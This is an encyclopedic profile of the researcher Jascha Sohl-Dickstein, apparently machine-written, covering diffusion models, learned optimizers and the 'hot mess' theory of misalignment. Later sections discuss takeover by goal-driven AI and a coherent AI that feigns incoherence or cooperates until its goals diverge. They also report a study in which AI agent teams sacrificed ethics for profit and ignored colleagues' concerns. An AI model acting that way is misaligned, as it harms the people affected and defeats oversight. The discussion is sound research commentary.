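# Jascha Sohl-Dickstein: diffusion models, AI risk and the "hot mess" theory of misalignment

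## Diffusion models and the years at Google

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein is a machine-learning researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. He is best known for inventing diffusion models, which generate images and other data by reversing a gradual addition of noise. In AI safety, he also proposed the hot mess theory of misalignment, the hypothesis that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

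He came to the field through computational neuroscience, earning a PhD in 2012 from the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience at UC Berkeley. A speaker biography from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, lists him next as a visiting scholar in Surya Ganguli's lab at Stanford and then as an academic resident at Khan Academy, an online-education charity. It then lists Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, where he became a senior staff research scientist and led a team. Google merged Brain into Google DeepMind in 2023. He has since moved to Anthropic, and the moderator of his August 2025 talk, *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, introduced him as a research scientist there.

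### Training, optimizers and dynamical systems

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Numbers standing for pixels or words go in, and other numbers come out. Training means adjusting the parameters until the output is useful. A loss function measures how bad the output is. The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly works out which way to move each parameter to lower the loss and takes a small step that way. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Sohl-Dickstein (2024) explains in *Neural network training makes beautiful fractals* that a rate that is too small makes training slow and expensive, and one that is too large sends the parameters towards infinity.

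An example with one parameter shows this. If the loss is $w^2$, its minimum is at $w = 0$ and its gradient is $2w$, so each step replaces $w$ with $w - \eta \cdot 2w$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $w$ starts at 1 and $\eta = 0.1$, each step multiplies $w$ by 0.8, and the values 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on approach zero. With $\eta = 1.1$, each step multiplies $w$ by −1.2, and the values 1, −1.2, 1.44, −1.73 and so on never converge.

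Both runs are dynamical systems, meaning that a rule determines the next state from the present state, whether or not the system moves toward a goal. Only the first run is an optimizer in the strict sense, a process whose steps move consistently toward a better value of one fixed objective. Engineers use the word more loosely for any update rule that they train networks with. The distinction matters for misalignment, which means an AI system acting in ways its developers or users did not intend. A system could do that because it pursues the wrong objective well, or because it does not steadily pursue any objective. Sohl-Dickstein later argued that the second kind of failure becomes more likely as AI gets smarter.

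### The 2015 paper

A generative model assigns a probability to every possible data point, such as an image, and generates new ones according to those probabilities. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) started from a trade-off between tractability and flexibility in such models. Tractable models, such as a single bell curve (a Gaussian), are easy to fit and calculate with but describe photographs very poorly. A flexible model can be built by dividing any non-negative function $\phi(x)$ by a constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities add up to one, and can in principle fit anything. But finding $Z$ means adding up $\phi$ over every possible image, which is generally infeasible. Existing approximations eased this trade-off but did not remove it.

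They got around this problem with an idea from the physics of systems out of equilibrium. A drop of ink spreading in water has a complicated shape, but each tiny movement is simple. So they destroyed a complicated distribution in many small steps and trained a network to undo each step, rather than trying to describe the distribution all at once.

The destruction is the forward process. At step $t$ it shrinks the data slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

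$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\epsilon_t$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise of variance 1, drawn separately for every pixel. The new value comes from a Gaussian centred on $\sqrt{1-\beta_t}$ times the old value, with variance $\beta_t$, the noise rate. Shrinking the old value keeps the spread constant, since data with variance 1 end the step with variance $(1-\beta_t) + \beta_t = 1$. Below, $q$ stands for the probabilities that this process produces.

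Suppose a data point starts at 2 and the noise rate is 0.1 at every step. After one step its mean is $2\sqrt{0.9}$, about 1.90, and its variance is 0.1. After $t$ steps the mean is $2 \times 0.9^{t/2}$ and the variance is $1 - 0.9^t$. These are about 1.18 and 0.65 after ten steps, and about 0.14 and 0.99 after fifty, which is almost a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. A point that started at −2 would have a mean of about −0.14 after fifty steps, so nobody could confidently tell from a single value which point it came from.

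Generation runs the other way, from pure noise back to data. Reversing a random process is hard in general, but a result of William Feller's from 1949 helps: if the steps are small enough, each reverse step has the same form as the forward one. Here that means another Gaussian. A network therefore has to supply only two things for each noisy input, the mean $f_\mu$ and the covariance $f_\Sigma$ of where the point stood one step earlier ($\mathcal{N}$ stands for a Gaussian with that mean and covariance):

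$$p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) = \mathcal{N}\left(x_{t-1};\ f_\mu(x_t,t),\ f_\Sigma(x_t,t)\right)$$

This is why the chains are long. The team used 1,000 steps for most of its image experiments. The drawback is that drawing one sample requires running the network once per step.

What remains is how to train it. Ideally one would maximise the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the real data, but computing that exactly means integrating over every path by which noise could have turned into a given image. Sohl-Dickstein and his co-authors averaged over paths that the forward process produces instead. With Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms) this yields a quantity $K$ that can never exceed the true log likelihood:

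$$K = -\sum_{t=2}^{T} \mathbb{E}_q\left[ D_{KL}\left( q(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, x_0)\ \|\ p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) \right) \right] + \text{entropy terms}$$

Pushing $K$ up is then a safe way to train. $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and the entropy terms do not depend on the reverse network. The first distribution inside the brackets describes where the point was one step earlier, given its starting position, which is known during training. In the earlier example, if the point that began at 2 is at 1.5 after two steps, its position after the first step has a mean of about 1.75 and a variance of about 0.05. The network gets only the 1.5 and the step number, and training pulls its answer towards 1.75. A whole dataset has many possible starting points, so the best answer is an average weighted by how probable each one is. This is how the network learns the structure of the data.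 Because everything is Gaussian, every term has an exact formula, which turns a hard probability problem into ordinary curve-fitting.

On "dead leaves", synthetic pictures of overlapping circles, the model scored 1.489 bits per pixel, beating the previous best of 1.244. On handwritten digits it scored 317 bits, a little behind the 325 of adversarial networks, a rival method then one year old. It could also fill in a missing patch in a photograph of bark, plausibly continuing a crack across the gap.

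### From a proof of concept to a standard method

Five years later Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, could still write that, to their knowledge, nobody had shown diffusion models producing high-quality samples. They then did it. Their main change was to have the network predict the noise itself. Take a clean image $x_0$, mix in known noise $\epsilon$, and penalise the squared error of the network's guess $\epsilon_\theta$:

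$$L_{\text{simple}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\ t\right) \right\|^2\right]$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the factors $(1-\beta)$ up to step $t$, the same shortcut as in the worked example. This loss drops the weights that the likelihood bound puts on each step, so training puts less emphasis on images that are already nearly clean. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, switching from the likelihood bound to this simplified loss cut the FID score from 13.51 to 3.17. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Training on the bound still gave better likelihoods.

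Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Google Brain, returned to the subject with Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, which appeared at ICLR in 2021. They let the number of steps go to infinity, so that the noise flows in continuously:

$$dx = f(x,t)\,dt + g(t)\,dw$$

The first term is a steady drift and the second is random jitter of size $g(t)$. The reverse equation has the same jitter, but its drift is $f(x,t) - g(t)^2 \nabla_x \log p_t(x)$. The only unknown is the last factor, the score, which points in the direction where noisy data become more probable. A network can estimate it. Diffusion models and a separate line of work on score matching turned out to be discretisations of the same scheme. Any off-the-shelf equation solver could now generate samples. A noise-free version of the reverse equation also gave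 exact likelihoods, where the 2015 paper had only a bound, and a model trained on plain images could colour or complete pictures without retraining. FID on CIFAR-10 fell to 2.20.

The method has since spread beyond still images. The survey *Video Diffusion Models* (2024) presents the same equations as the basis for generating video. In materials science, *DiffSyn* (2025) uses the forward process and the noise-prediction loss almost unchanged to plan how to synthesise materials.

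### BIG-bench

While at Google, Sohl-Dickstein also helped to organise BIG-bench, a collaborative test of what language models can do. Synced covered its release in *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* (2022). The benchmark had 204 tasks, which its makers meant to be extremely difficult, but Sohl-Dickstein recalled in the 2025 talk that other groups were claiming superhuman performance on parts of it before the organisers had published their own paper.

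### Learned optimizers and the edge of trainability

Much of his remaining work at Google was on meta-learning, which replaces hand-designed parts of the training process with learned ones. The largest result was VeLO, a small neural network that trains other neural networks by taking in gradients and outputting parameter updates, in place of a fixed rule like the one for $w$ above. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (*VeLO*, 2022), with Sohl-Dickstein as senior author, trained it in two nested loops. In the inner loop, VeLO trains a network from start to finish, and in the outer loop, the team adjusts VeLO's own parameters so that the inner run ends with a lower loss. They repeated this over a wide variety of tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months of compute (a TPU is Google's AI chip).

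On a benchmark of 83 fairly small tasks, VeLO trained every model faster than Adam, the standard hand-designed rule, even when Adam's learning rate was tuned for each task. It was more than four times faster on about half of them. A single run of VeLO also beat a 1,000-trial search over the settings of a stronger rule on more than 85% of the tasks.

VeLO fell behind on models above roughly 500 million parameters and on runs approaching 200,000 steps or more, both at or beyond the limits of its own training. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and performed worse than an untuned rival. Because the team scored VeLO only on the final loss, the loss may stall or even rise partway through a run, then drop sharply just before the end. The user must therefore supply the total number of steps in advance, which *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an independent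 evaluation, lists as a caveat. In 52% of experiments, letting VeLO run past that total gave the worst result of the options Metz and colleagues compared.

In the outer loop, the ordinary gradient is nearly useless because the course of an inner run is extremely sensitive to the exact values of VeLO's parameters. The team instead averaged over many randomly perturbed copies of VeLO, which amounts to descending a smoothed version of the loss landscape. They report that such training is often extremely unstable without this smoothing.

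*The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) offers an explanation for why the landscape is so rough. A fractal is a shape that shows new detail at every magnification. The boundary of the Mandelbrot set, for example, separates values of $c$ for which iterating $z^2 + c$ gives a bounded sequence from values for which the sequence grows without limit. Training a network also iterates a function, and it can also converge or diverge. Sohl-Dickstein trained a tiny network with 16 hidden units on a fine grid of two learning rates, one per layer, using the same starting parameters and data each time. Each run lasted 500 or sometimes 1,000 steps. He then zoomed in on the border between the learning rates where training converged and those where it diverged, doubling the magnification about fifty times.

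The border stayed intricate over more than ten powers of ten, down to the limit of 16-digit arithmetic. The same happened in all six set-ups, including a network with no nonlinearity, training on a single data point, and training on random batches. He had expected the noise from random batches to erase the fine structure. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) gives the range of fractal dimensions he measured as 1.17 to 1.98. A smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2.

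The border matters in practice because the best learning rates usually lie right beside it. The fastest training uses nearly the largest step that does not make training diverge. Any automatic search for better settings, including VeLO's outer loop, therefore moves toward the region where a tiny change can make training fail. Apart from the random-batch case, these experiments involved no chance. The update rule was known exactly and each run was repeatable, yet the outcome near the border could not be predicted without doing the run.

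I would be cautious about generalizing from this result. Sohl-Dickstein chose the regions to zoom into by hand, and he points out that some stretches of the border are not fractal. When the input layer's learning rate is very small, for example, only the last layer trains, and the problem reduces to linear regression. The experiments also measured whether and how fast training converges, not how a trained system behaves. Still, the effect does not seem to be limited to one toy network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produced fractal borders by adding a cosine ripple to a simple loss, once the ripple was strong enough to make the loss non-convex, and *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* found fractal-like borders in decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

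## The 2023 survey on intelligence and coherence

In March 2023, while still at Google Brain, Sohl-Dickstein published a blog post called *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. Its target is one well-known story of how AI could lead to catastrophe, which he breaks into four steps:

1. Developers improve AI models until the models are as intelligent as the smartest humans.
2. Further improvement, by people or by the models themselves, produces superintelligence, meaning machines much more intelligent than any human or human institution.
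3. Superintelligent machines are extremely effective at achieving whatever goal their programming or training gave them.
4. If that goal differs even slightly from human values, the outcome is disastrous.

The fourth step relies on instrumental goals, intermediate aims that help with almost any final aim. Even without hostility towards governments, a powerful enough machine with the task of maximising a company's paperclip output would take control of them, because that would help it make more paperclips. Sohl-Dickstein mostly accepts this step, and had already argued in a post on Goodhart's law that optimising hard for a slightly wrong target can end in disaster.

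Sohl-Dickstein doubts the third step. A highly intelligent machine is effective at one goal only if it keeps pursuing that goal across situations and over time, without drifting to other goals or undoing its own work. In this debate, coherence means how well one consistent set of goals explains an entity's behaviour. The third step assumes what he calls supercoherence, behaviour much more coherent than that of any human or human institution.

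### Reasons to doubt supercoherence

Humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, and Sohl-Dickstein thinks we are a mess. We hold inconsistent goals, change them and sabotage ourselves, and it isn't clear that smarter people do this any less. The language models of early 2023 also looked erratic to him. When one misbehaved, it did something ill-conceived and was almost never pursuing a clear goal other than its instructions. A small change in the prompt's wording or the random seed (the number that fixes the model's chance choices) could change what it did. His more theoretical reason is that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones. Acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint, and he expects it to become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and therefore more complex.

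Sohl-Dickstein argues that training a model to lower a well-defined loss is not enough to supply its goal, because people then use the model on tasks where that loss no longer applies. Predicting the next word of a web page is very different from most of what users want. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, usually lacks a fixed objective even during training. The model often learns from outdated data generated by its earlier versions, and often alongside a second network that is also changing. He thinks this process resembles a dynamical system more than an optimizer.

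The observation about language models was likely to become outdated. In a reply to *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named Jakub wrote that people had incentives to make language models more goal-directed, and pointed to early attempts such as AutoGPT. By February 2026, the leading AI companies were putting considerable effort into systems that reliably solve very hard problems over long periods, according to *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong. That effort does not guarantee supercoherence, but it means nobody can assume that models will stay as erratic as they were in 2023.

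### How the survey worked

Sohl-Dickstein wanted to test the assumption empirically. There is no accepted way to measure intelligence or coherence across ants, companies and neural networks. But the argument for catastrophe is stated in the same vague terms, so he measured how people apply them.

Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people he knew. All had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or, most commonly, both. Four of them listed well-known machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One of the intelligence raters had also listed the organisms.

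The intelligence raters answered the question "How intelligent is this entity?" They were told that this meant capability and "explicitly not" competence, and that they should try to ignore how effectively the entity used its intelligence. The coherence raters were asked one question, phrased in three ways: how well they could explain the entity's behaviour as trying to "optimize a single fixed utility function" (one unchanging score for how good each outcome is), how well its behaviour fit "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and to what degree it was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". They were told to judge machine-learning models by their behaviour in use, not during training.

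Sohl-Dickstein took several precautions against bias. He did not tell the participants his hypothesis, he used their lists instead of choosing examples himself, and he shuffled the starting order for each rater. Nobody rated both attributes, so raters had no reason to think about how the two were related. He also promised to keep the names of the ranked humans private, to encourage honest answers. However, the human list covers only people of about median intelligence and above, because its compiler was uncomfortable naming people whom others see as unusually stupid.

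### The results

Sohl-Dickstein averaged each entity's rank across the raters and plotted intelligence against coherence. Within each category (living creatures, organisations and AI models), the entities that one group considered more intelligent tended to be those that the other group considered less coherent. Jakub describes the correlation as strong for living creatures and AI models and moderate for organisations.

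When all the categories were plotted together, each formed a separate downward trend. At the same judged intelligence, AI models were rated far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain this, because extra intelligence persists only if animals use it to increase their fitness. He is wary of comparing across categories, with good reason. At least one rater placed every organisation above every individual human, because organisations consist of humans and the rater saw no other way to compare them. A reader who checked the published rankings found that only two of the five intelligence raters had put GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, above an oak tree.

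The intelligence raters mostly agreed with one another, but the coherence raters often gave very different orderings. Sohl-Dickstein reports that the trend is still larger than the error bars on the averages. This supports the result only if the raters were all estimating the same thing. Suppose half of them put the oak tree near the top because its behaviour is simple, and the other half put it in the middle because it hardly has goals. The average would be a rank that none of them would agree with, and adding more raters would shrink the error bar without making the average more meaningful.

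### What the raters may have been judging

The wording of the coherence question probably contributed to the disagreement. One reader commenting on the 2026 LessWrong critique pointed out that the question mixes at least two ideas. The phrases about a utility function and a consistent set of goals suggest something that wants one well-defined thing, while the phrase about self-undermining behaviour concerns whether an entity's parts work against each other.

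These two readings can lead to different ratings. Someone who keeps making the same resolution and dropping it, without changing their approach, is working against themselves. Someone who runs a business, raises children and plays serious chess may do all three well, although no simple goal explains their life. A rater thinking about simple goals would mark both people down, while a rater thinking about self-sabotage would mark down only the first. A thermostat would rate well on either reading, mostly because its function is so simple.

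The difference matters because the argument for catastrophe does not need simple goals. An AI with a hundred unrelated aims could be as dangerous as a paperclip maximiser if it pursued them competently. If the correlation mainly reflects simplicity, it shows only that smarter things do more complicated things, which hardly anyone would dispute. Evidence that smarter agents sabotage themselves more would be a problem for step three, but the survey cannot separate self-sabotage from complexity.

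Sohl-Dickstein himself worries that people may mistake crows' well-motivated actions for incoherence. Crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones, but they are smarter, so people understand less of what they do.

The way the participants drew up the lists could also have created part of the correlation. People can list only institutions they have heard of, and an institution might become well known by being clever or single-minded. Those that are neither mostly stay obscure. Even if the two traits were unrelated across all institutions, the famous ones that lacked one trait would tend to have the other, creating a negative correlation. This explanation works less well for plants and animals.

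These problems make the survey's later use questionable. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, presents the survey again alongside new experiments on AI models. It inverts the coherence ranks and labels the result "error-incoherence", which elsewhere in the paper means the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs. But the raters never estimated errors or compared runs, so the paper uses one name for two different measures. Anthropic's post about the study describes the raters as experts, which is fair for neural networks but hard to justify for oak trees and the US Congress.

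### Capability times coherence

Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive rather than definitive, because it collected the subjective judgements of a few people with similar backgrounds. He also warned that the trend might stop at some level of intelligence. A sufficiently intelligent system might examine its own behaviour and make itself more coherent, as people perhaps do when they form organisations with a mission. He wrote that if researchers saw intelligence and coherence rising together, they should take it as a warning sign.

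Another of his caveats does more damage to his conclusion. An agent could become less coherent and still get better at achieving its objectives, because what counts is roughly a product:

$$\text{effective capability} \approx \text{total capability} \times \text{fraction applied coherently}$$

For example, a hypothetical agent with a capability of 10 and a coherence of 0.8 has an effective capability of 8. A much less coherent agent, with a capability of 100 and a coherence of 0.3, has an effective capability of 30, almost four times as much. Its coherence would have to fall to 0.08 for the two agents to be equally effective. More generally, when capability grows by some factor, effective capability falls only if coherence shrinks by a larger factor.

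The survey cannot show which of these happens, because a ranking gives the order of the entities but not the distances between them. The intelligence raters were also told to ignore how well each entity uses its abilities, so the survey did not measure effective capability. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that the question was unresolved and wrote that researchers could and should measure effective capability by experiment.

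There is reason to expect the product of intelligence and coherence to grow. Developers want models that get things done, so they select for coherence as well as intelligence, and a model too incoherent to finish its work will lose out to one that can. Coherence need not rise at every step, but this pressure works against any loss of coherence large enough to cancel the gains in capability.

### The objections of 2023

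Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, thought the survey's accuracy was irrelevant. In Gwern's reading, the argument depends on the plainly false premise that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. Humans are less coherent than amoebas in the survey's sense, yet they kill amoebas all the time by pouring bleach down the drain, usually without noticing. The US Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence and still passes laws that people have to obey.

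A weaker premise, that the less coherent of two equally powerful agents does less harm, would be more plausible. Gwern replied that we would then need to know how fast coherence falls as power rises, and whether existing estimates of an agent's power already allow for its incoherence. The survey answers neither question. The made-up agents also illustrate Gwern's point about accidents. The weaker one has 2 units of capability that do not serve its goal and the stronger one has 70, and this capability can still do damage.

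Jakub made a similar argument about deliberate harm. If someone gave Congress, or a random person, the power to achieve almost anything, Jakub would expect them to pursue instrumental goals effectively despite being hot messes. On this view, taking control requires an agent to be somewhat coherent, not supercoherent. Jakub also doubted that most alignment researchers assume supercoherence, and concluded that the post was only weak evidence against existential risk from AI.

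Jakub's notes quote Lauro Langosco, who proposed asking how much influence a system exerts on its environment instead of whether it is coherent or a mess. Humans are inconsistent, but they build roads and helicopters, which would almost never appear unless someone was trying to build them. On this view, an AI is dangerous if it can push the world strongly towards outcomes that people did not choose, regardless of how coherent its goals are.

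The 2026 LessWrong critique calls Gwern's comment a sufficient refutation of the 2023 post, which is a little too strong. Sohl-Dickstein never claimed that incoherent AI would be harmless. He compared its risks to industrial accidents and misinformation, and Jakub reports that he later described losing control of a collection of hot messes as a worryingly plausible scenario. His narrower claim, that a failing AI may not be steadily pursuing any one goal, is compatible with everything Gwern wrote. He was also right that step three needs its own argument, because intelligence and coherence are different properties. But he was wrong to infer that people should therefore worry less about AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all intellectual tasks) as an existential risk. That would not follow even if the survey had measured coherence perfectly.

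Sohl-Dickstein also thought that incoherence would at least give people warning. A subtly misaligned, supercoherent AI might cooperate until its goal conflicted with human interests, whereas incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development. Jakub was sceptical, and asked whether DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, had been obviously incoherent throughout its development. A very clever and coherent system could also pretend to be a mess, so visible incoherence is weaker reassurance than Sohl-Dickstein suggested.

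Better evidence would have to come from behaviour rather than opinion. For animals and organisations, Sohl-Dickstein proposed finding a limited resource, such as food, time or money, and estimating how much of it they use for activities with no direct link to survival, reproduction or the organisation's mission. For AI models, he proposed testing how much performance varies with small changes to the task or the random seed. He also suggested framing the hypothesis in terms of bias and variance, the consistent and inconsistent parts of a model's error. This framing became the basis of the 2026 study.

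## Views on AI risk and the move to Anthropic

In November 2022, four months before the hot mess post, Sohl-Dickstein wrote about nearly the opposite danger, a system that pursues its target too well. His essay *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* starts from Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, but schools are an easier example. If a government judges schools by test scores, teachers spend more time on the test, and the scores become a worse guide to what pupils know.

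Under the ordinary form of Goodhart's law, a measure loses its value when people optimise it. Sohl-Dickstein proposes a strong version, in which optimising the measure effectively makes the thing people care about worse, and can leave it much worse than if they had done nothing.

A proxy goal is a measurable target that someone pursues in place of what they really want. Suppose the proxy is $x$ and the true goal is $x - 0.1x^2$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 adds 0.9 to the true goal, so at first the proxy works well. The true goal peaks at 2.5 when $x = 5$, falls back to zero at $x = 10$, and reaches −20 at $x = 20$. An optimizer that responds only to $x$ will keep raising it past the peak, and beyond $x = 10$ the true goal is lower than if $x$ had stayed at zero.

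### Overfitting as a model of society

Sohl-Dickstein's evidence comes from machine learning. Someone who trains an image classifier wants it to label new pictures correctly, but has to train it on a different set of pictures. At first, performance improves on both sets. Later, performance on the new pictures stalls and then often gets worse, even as performance on the training pictures keeps improving. Engineers call this overfitting. Sohl-Dickstein thinks institutions overfit too. For example, paying scientists a bonus for every publication can lead to incorrect papers and collusion between reviewers and authors.

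He suggests borrowing the engineers' remedies. One is to choose a better proxy. Another is regularisation, which penalises extreme behaviour of any kind. A court fee that rose with the square of the number of lawsuits a company filed would do this. Engineers also add noise, which a school could do by holding tests at random times so that pupils cannot cram. He calls early stopping the most effective remedy in machine learning. It means monitoring performance on separate data and stopping when it starts to fall, at $x = 5$ in the example above.

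Early stopping works only if somebody can measure the true goal, or something close to it. An engineer can do this by setting aside some pictures for testing, but a country has no second school system to test on, and governments use proxies largely because the real goal is hard to measure. The analogy is therefore more useful for explaining how institutions go wrong than for deciding when to stop optimizing a proxy.

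The strong version also has an important exception. Sohl-Dickstein fitted three models to the same ten data points. The 4-parameter model couldn't fit them exactly but produced a smooth curve close to them. The 10-parameter model fit every point but swung wildly in between. The 10,000-parameter model fit every point and stayed smooth. More capability can therefore cure overfitting as well as cause it, but he calls it a terrible idea to blindly make institutions better at pursuing the wrong goals.

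The essay is consistent with the hot mess theory, because the steady pressure towards a proxy can come from outside the AI. For example, markets keep rewarding profit whether or not the AI models that companies use have stable goals.

### The 2023 list of risks

Sohl-Dickstein set out his wider fears in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, which he published in September 2023. The main ones were targeted manipulation, autonomous weapons, mass unemployment, surveillance and subjugation, the failure of social institutions, extreme concentration of power, and loss of human control. He expected AI to do far more good than harm, but he also expected many of these problems to arrive at once, which would make each harder to handle.

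On manipulation, he pointed out that social media sites already held his attention for hours just by choosing among existing posts. Future AI could use a record of a person's past behaviour to generate text, sound and video tailored to them. As a defence, he proposed a filter that would rewrite a message to keep its information and remove the manipulative parts. He also thought companies and governments could hand over one decision after another because AI made them better and more cheaply, until people no longer controlled their own society, even if machines never rebelled. He was not sure this would be a dystopia, though he would regret it.

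He proposed four criteria for deciding which risks to work on:

- how probable the risk is
- how severe the harm would be
- whether the harm would leave society less able to deal with later risks
- whether the person choosing has unusual skills or resources for reducing it

The third criterion is his reply to people who care only about extinction. He argues that a society in the middle of mass unemployment or political breakdown will struggle to cooperate on anything, including preventing extinction.

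Sohl-Dickstein thought AI was unlikely to pursue a misaligned goal with superhuman ability, but that the harm could be severe and the risk was worth taking seriously. He gave no number for the probability. He also thought the risk was popular among researchers because it was the only one that seemed solvable by thinking hard and doing good technical work. That may be true, but the prospect of a technical solution is also a reason for people like him to work on it. By his fourth criterion, a machine-learning researcher should probably give misalignment more attention than a lawyer or an economist should.

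In a footnote to the hot mess post, Sohl-Dickstein had already listed other routes to catastrophe that seemed at least as plausible to him. Two of them could happen even if AI obeyed its owner. In one, a powerful state tells a well-aligned superintelligent AI to make everyone in the world compliant forever. In the other, AI outcompetes people at every paid task, and they eventually run out of money for food.

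### Concentrated power and the move to Anthropic

In the 2023 list, Sohl-Dickstein warned that if a small group controls the most advanced AI, the group's quirks, selfish interests and internal politics could affect everyone else on a massive scale. His examples were the leaderships of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and China. He advised researchers to work for the most responsible organisations, and for ones that would increase the number of responsible developers, so that no single organisation would win the race. He acknowledged that having more organisations at the frontier also brings risks. He was similarly undecided about releasing models openly, which spreads power but makes misuse easier.

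Sohl-Dickstein later joined Anthropic, one of the companies he had named. He moved between March 2023, when he was still at Google, and August 2025, when he spoke at MIT as an Anthropic researcher. His slides for that talk list reasons why many academics work in industry, with a raised-hand symbol to include himself: more leverage over the future, better access to cutting-edge problems, more resources and, in brackets, more money. These reasons explain why he left academic research, but they would apply to Google as well as to Anthropic. His 2023 advice is consistent with the later move, but calling it the motive would be a guess.

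In January 2025 he compared aligning systems built from many AIs to good governance. The comparison suggests that well-behaved AIs can form a harmful system, just as decent people can staff a harmful institution. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), with Sohl-Dickstein as last author, tested a similar idea in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave single AI agents and teams built from the same model 12 tasks in which business success conflicted with ethics. Ten were consultancy jobs based on real enforcement actions by US federal agencies, and two were software projects. For the consultancy jobs, the ethics score measured how well a proposal followed principles from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

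On average, the teams did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from its loans. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers because it judged this to be predatory lending. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. Agents with narrow jobs often ignored the wider problem, and some stopped emailing colleagues who raised ethical concerns. Single agents also refused more often, but when Shen and colleagues removed all refusals, about 78% of the ethics gap remained.

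The results support the first half of the governance comparison, that good members do not guarantee a good organisation. They give less support to the idea that better organisation would fix the problem. In their blog post about the study, Shen and colleagues report that flat, hierarchical and hub-and-spoke teams behaved similarly, while the choice of model made a large difference. The gap on the consultancy tasks was much smaller with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent.

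### The 2025 talk

Sohl-Dickstein gave the talk *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene* at Harvard and MIT in August 2025, and again at an ICLR workshop in April 2026. The Anthropocene is a proposed geological epoch in which human activity shapes the planet. The title suggests that this epoch could be very short, because people may soon stop being the main intellects driving global change.

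One of Sohl-Dickstein's arguments compares the computation used in AI training with that of the human brain. He estimated that if every synapse performs one basic arithmetic operation per millisecond, a brain performs about a trillion petaflops in a lifetime, or $10^{12} \times 10^{15} = 10^{27}$ operations. That was only slightly more than the largest AI training run at the time. He did not give the number of synapses, but eighty years is about $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ milliseconds, so his total requires about $4 \times 10^{14}$ synapses. Common estimates range from $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$, so his arithmetic is reasonable as a rough figure. Its weak point is the assumption of one operation per millisecond, which could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

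A listener objected that the estimate leaves out evolution. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the human genome compresses to about 700 megabytes, of which at most a few hundred concern the development of the nervous system. But a small result can take a lot of work to find. A learning rate, for example, is a single number, but finding a good one can take a thousand training runs. The objection does not undermine his more modest conclusion that brain-sized computation makes human-level AI more plausible, though it is not sufficient and probably not necessary.

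He expects AI to do most intellectual work within a few years, and his practical advice follows from that. A researcher who spends two years on a problem may find that a new model could have solved it in three days. He therefore recommends fast, targeted projects in fairly large collaborations, though he says he finds it horrifying that this discourages open-ended exploration. He asks how much good a project would do if it worked perfectly, whether it would still matter when finished, and whether more computing power would make it more useful or redundant. He also asks how much effort it would take, why he is the right person to do it, and how many others are doing the same thing. If everyone immediately agrees that a project is a good idea, he takes that as a bad sign, because ten other groups are probably already working on it.

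His career advice is less convincing. He argues that AI creates a level of risk nobody can avoid, so people should stop trading reward for safety and choose the option with the most upside. But some choices are still safer than others, and someone who expects to lose their income in five years may have more reason than before to take a secure job and save.

In the talk, he also returned to the fears of 2023. He suggested taxing the text that AI models generate and giving the proceeds to the public, to support people who lose their jobs. He would probably exempt the models' internal reasoning, because taxing it would encourage companies to compress it until nobody could interpret it, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

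### How the forecasts have held up

In September 2023 Sohl-Dickstein guessed that broadly human-level AI was more than 4 and less than 40 years away, or between 2027 and 2063. In August 2025 he told his audience to plan for machines that could do their intellectual work in roughly 2 to 5 years, or between 2027 and 2030. The latest date moved 33 years earlier, and the earliest hardly changed. Part of the shift may be because the later forecast covers only intellectual tasks.

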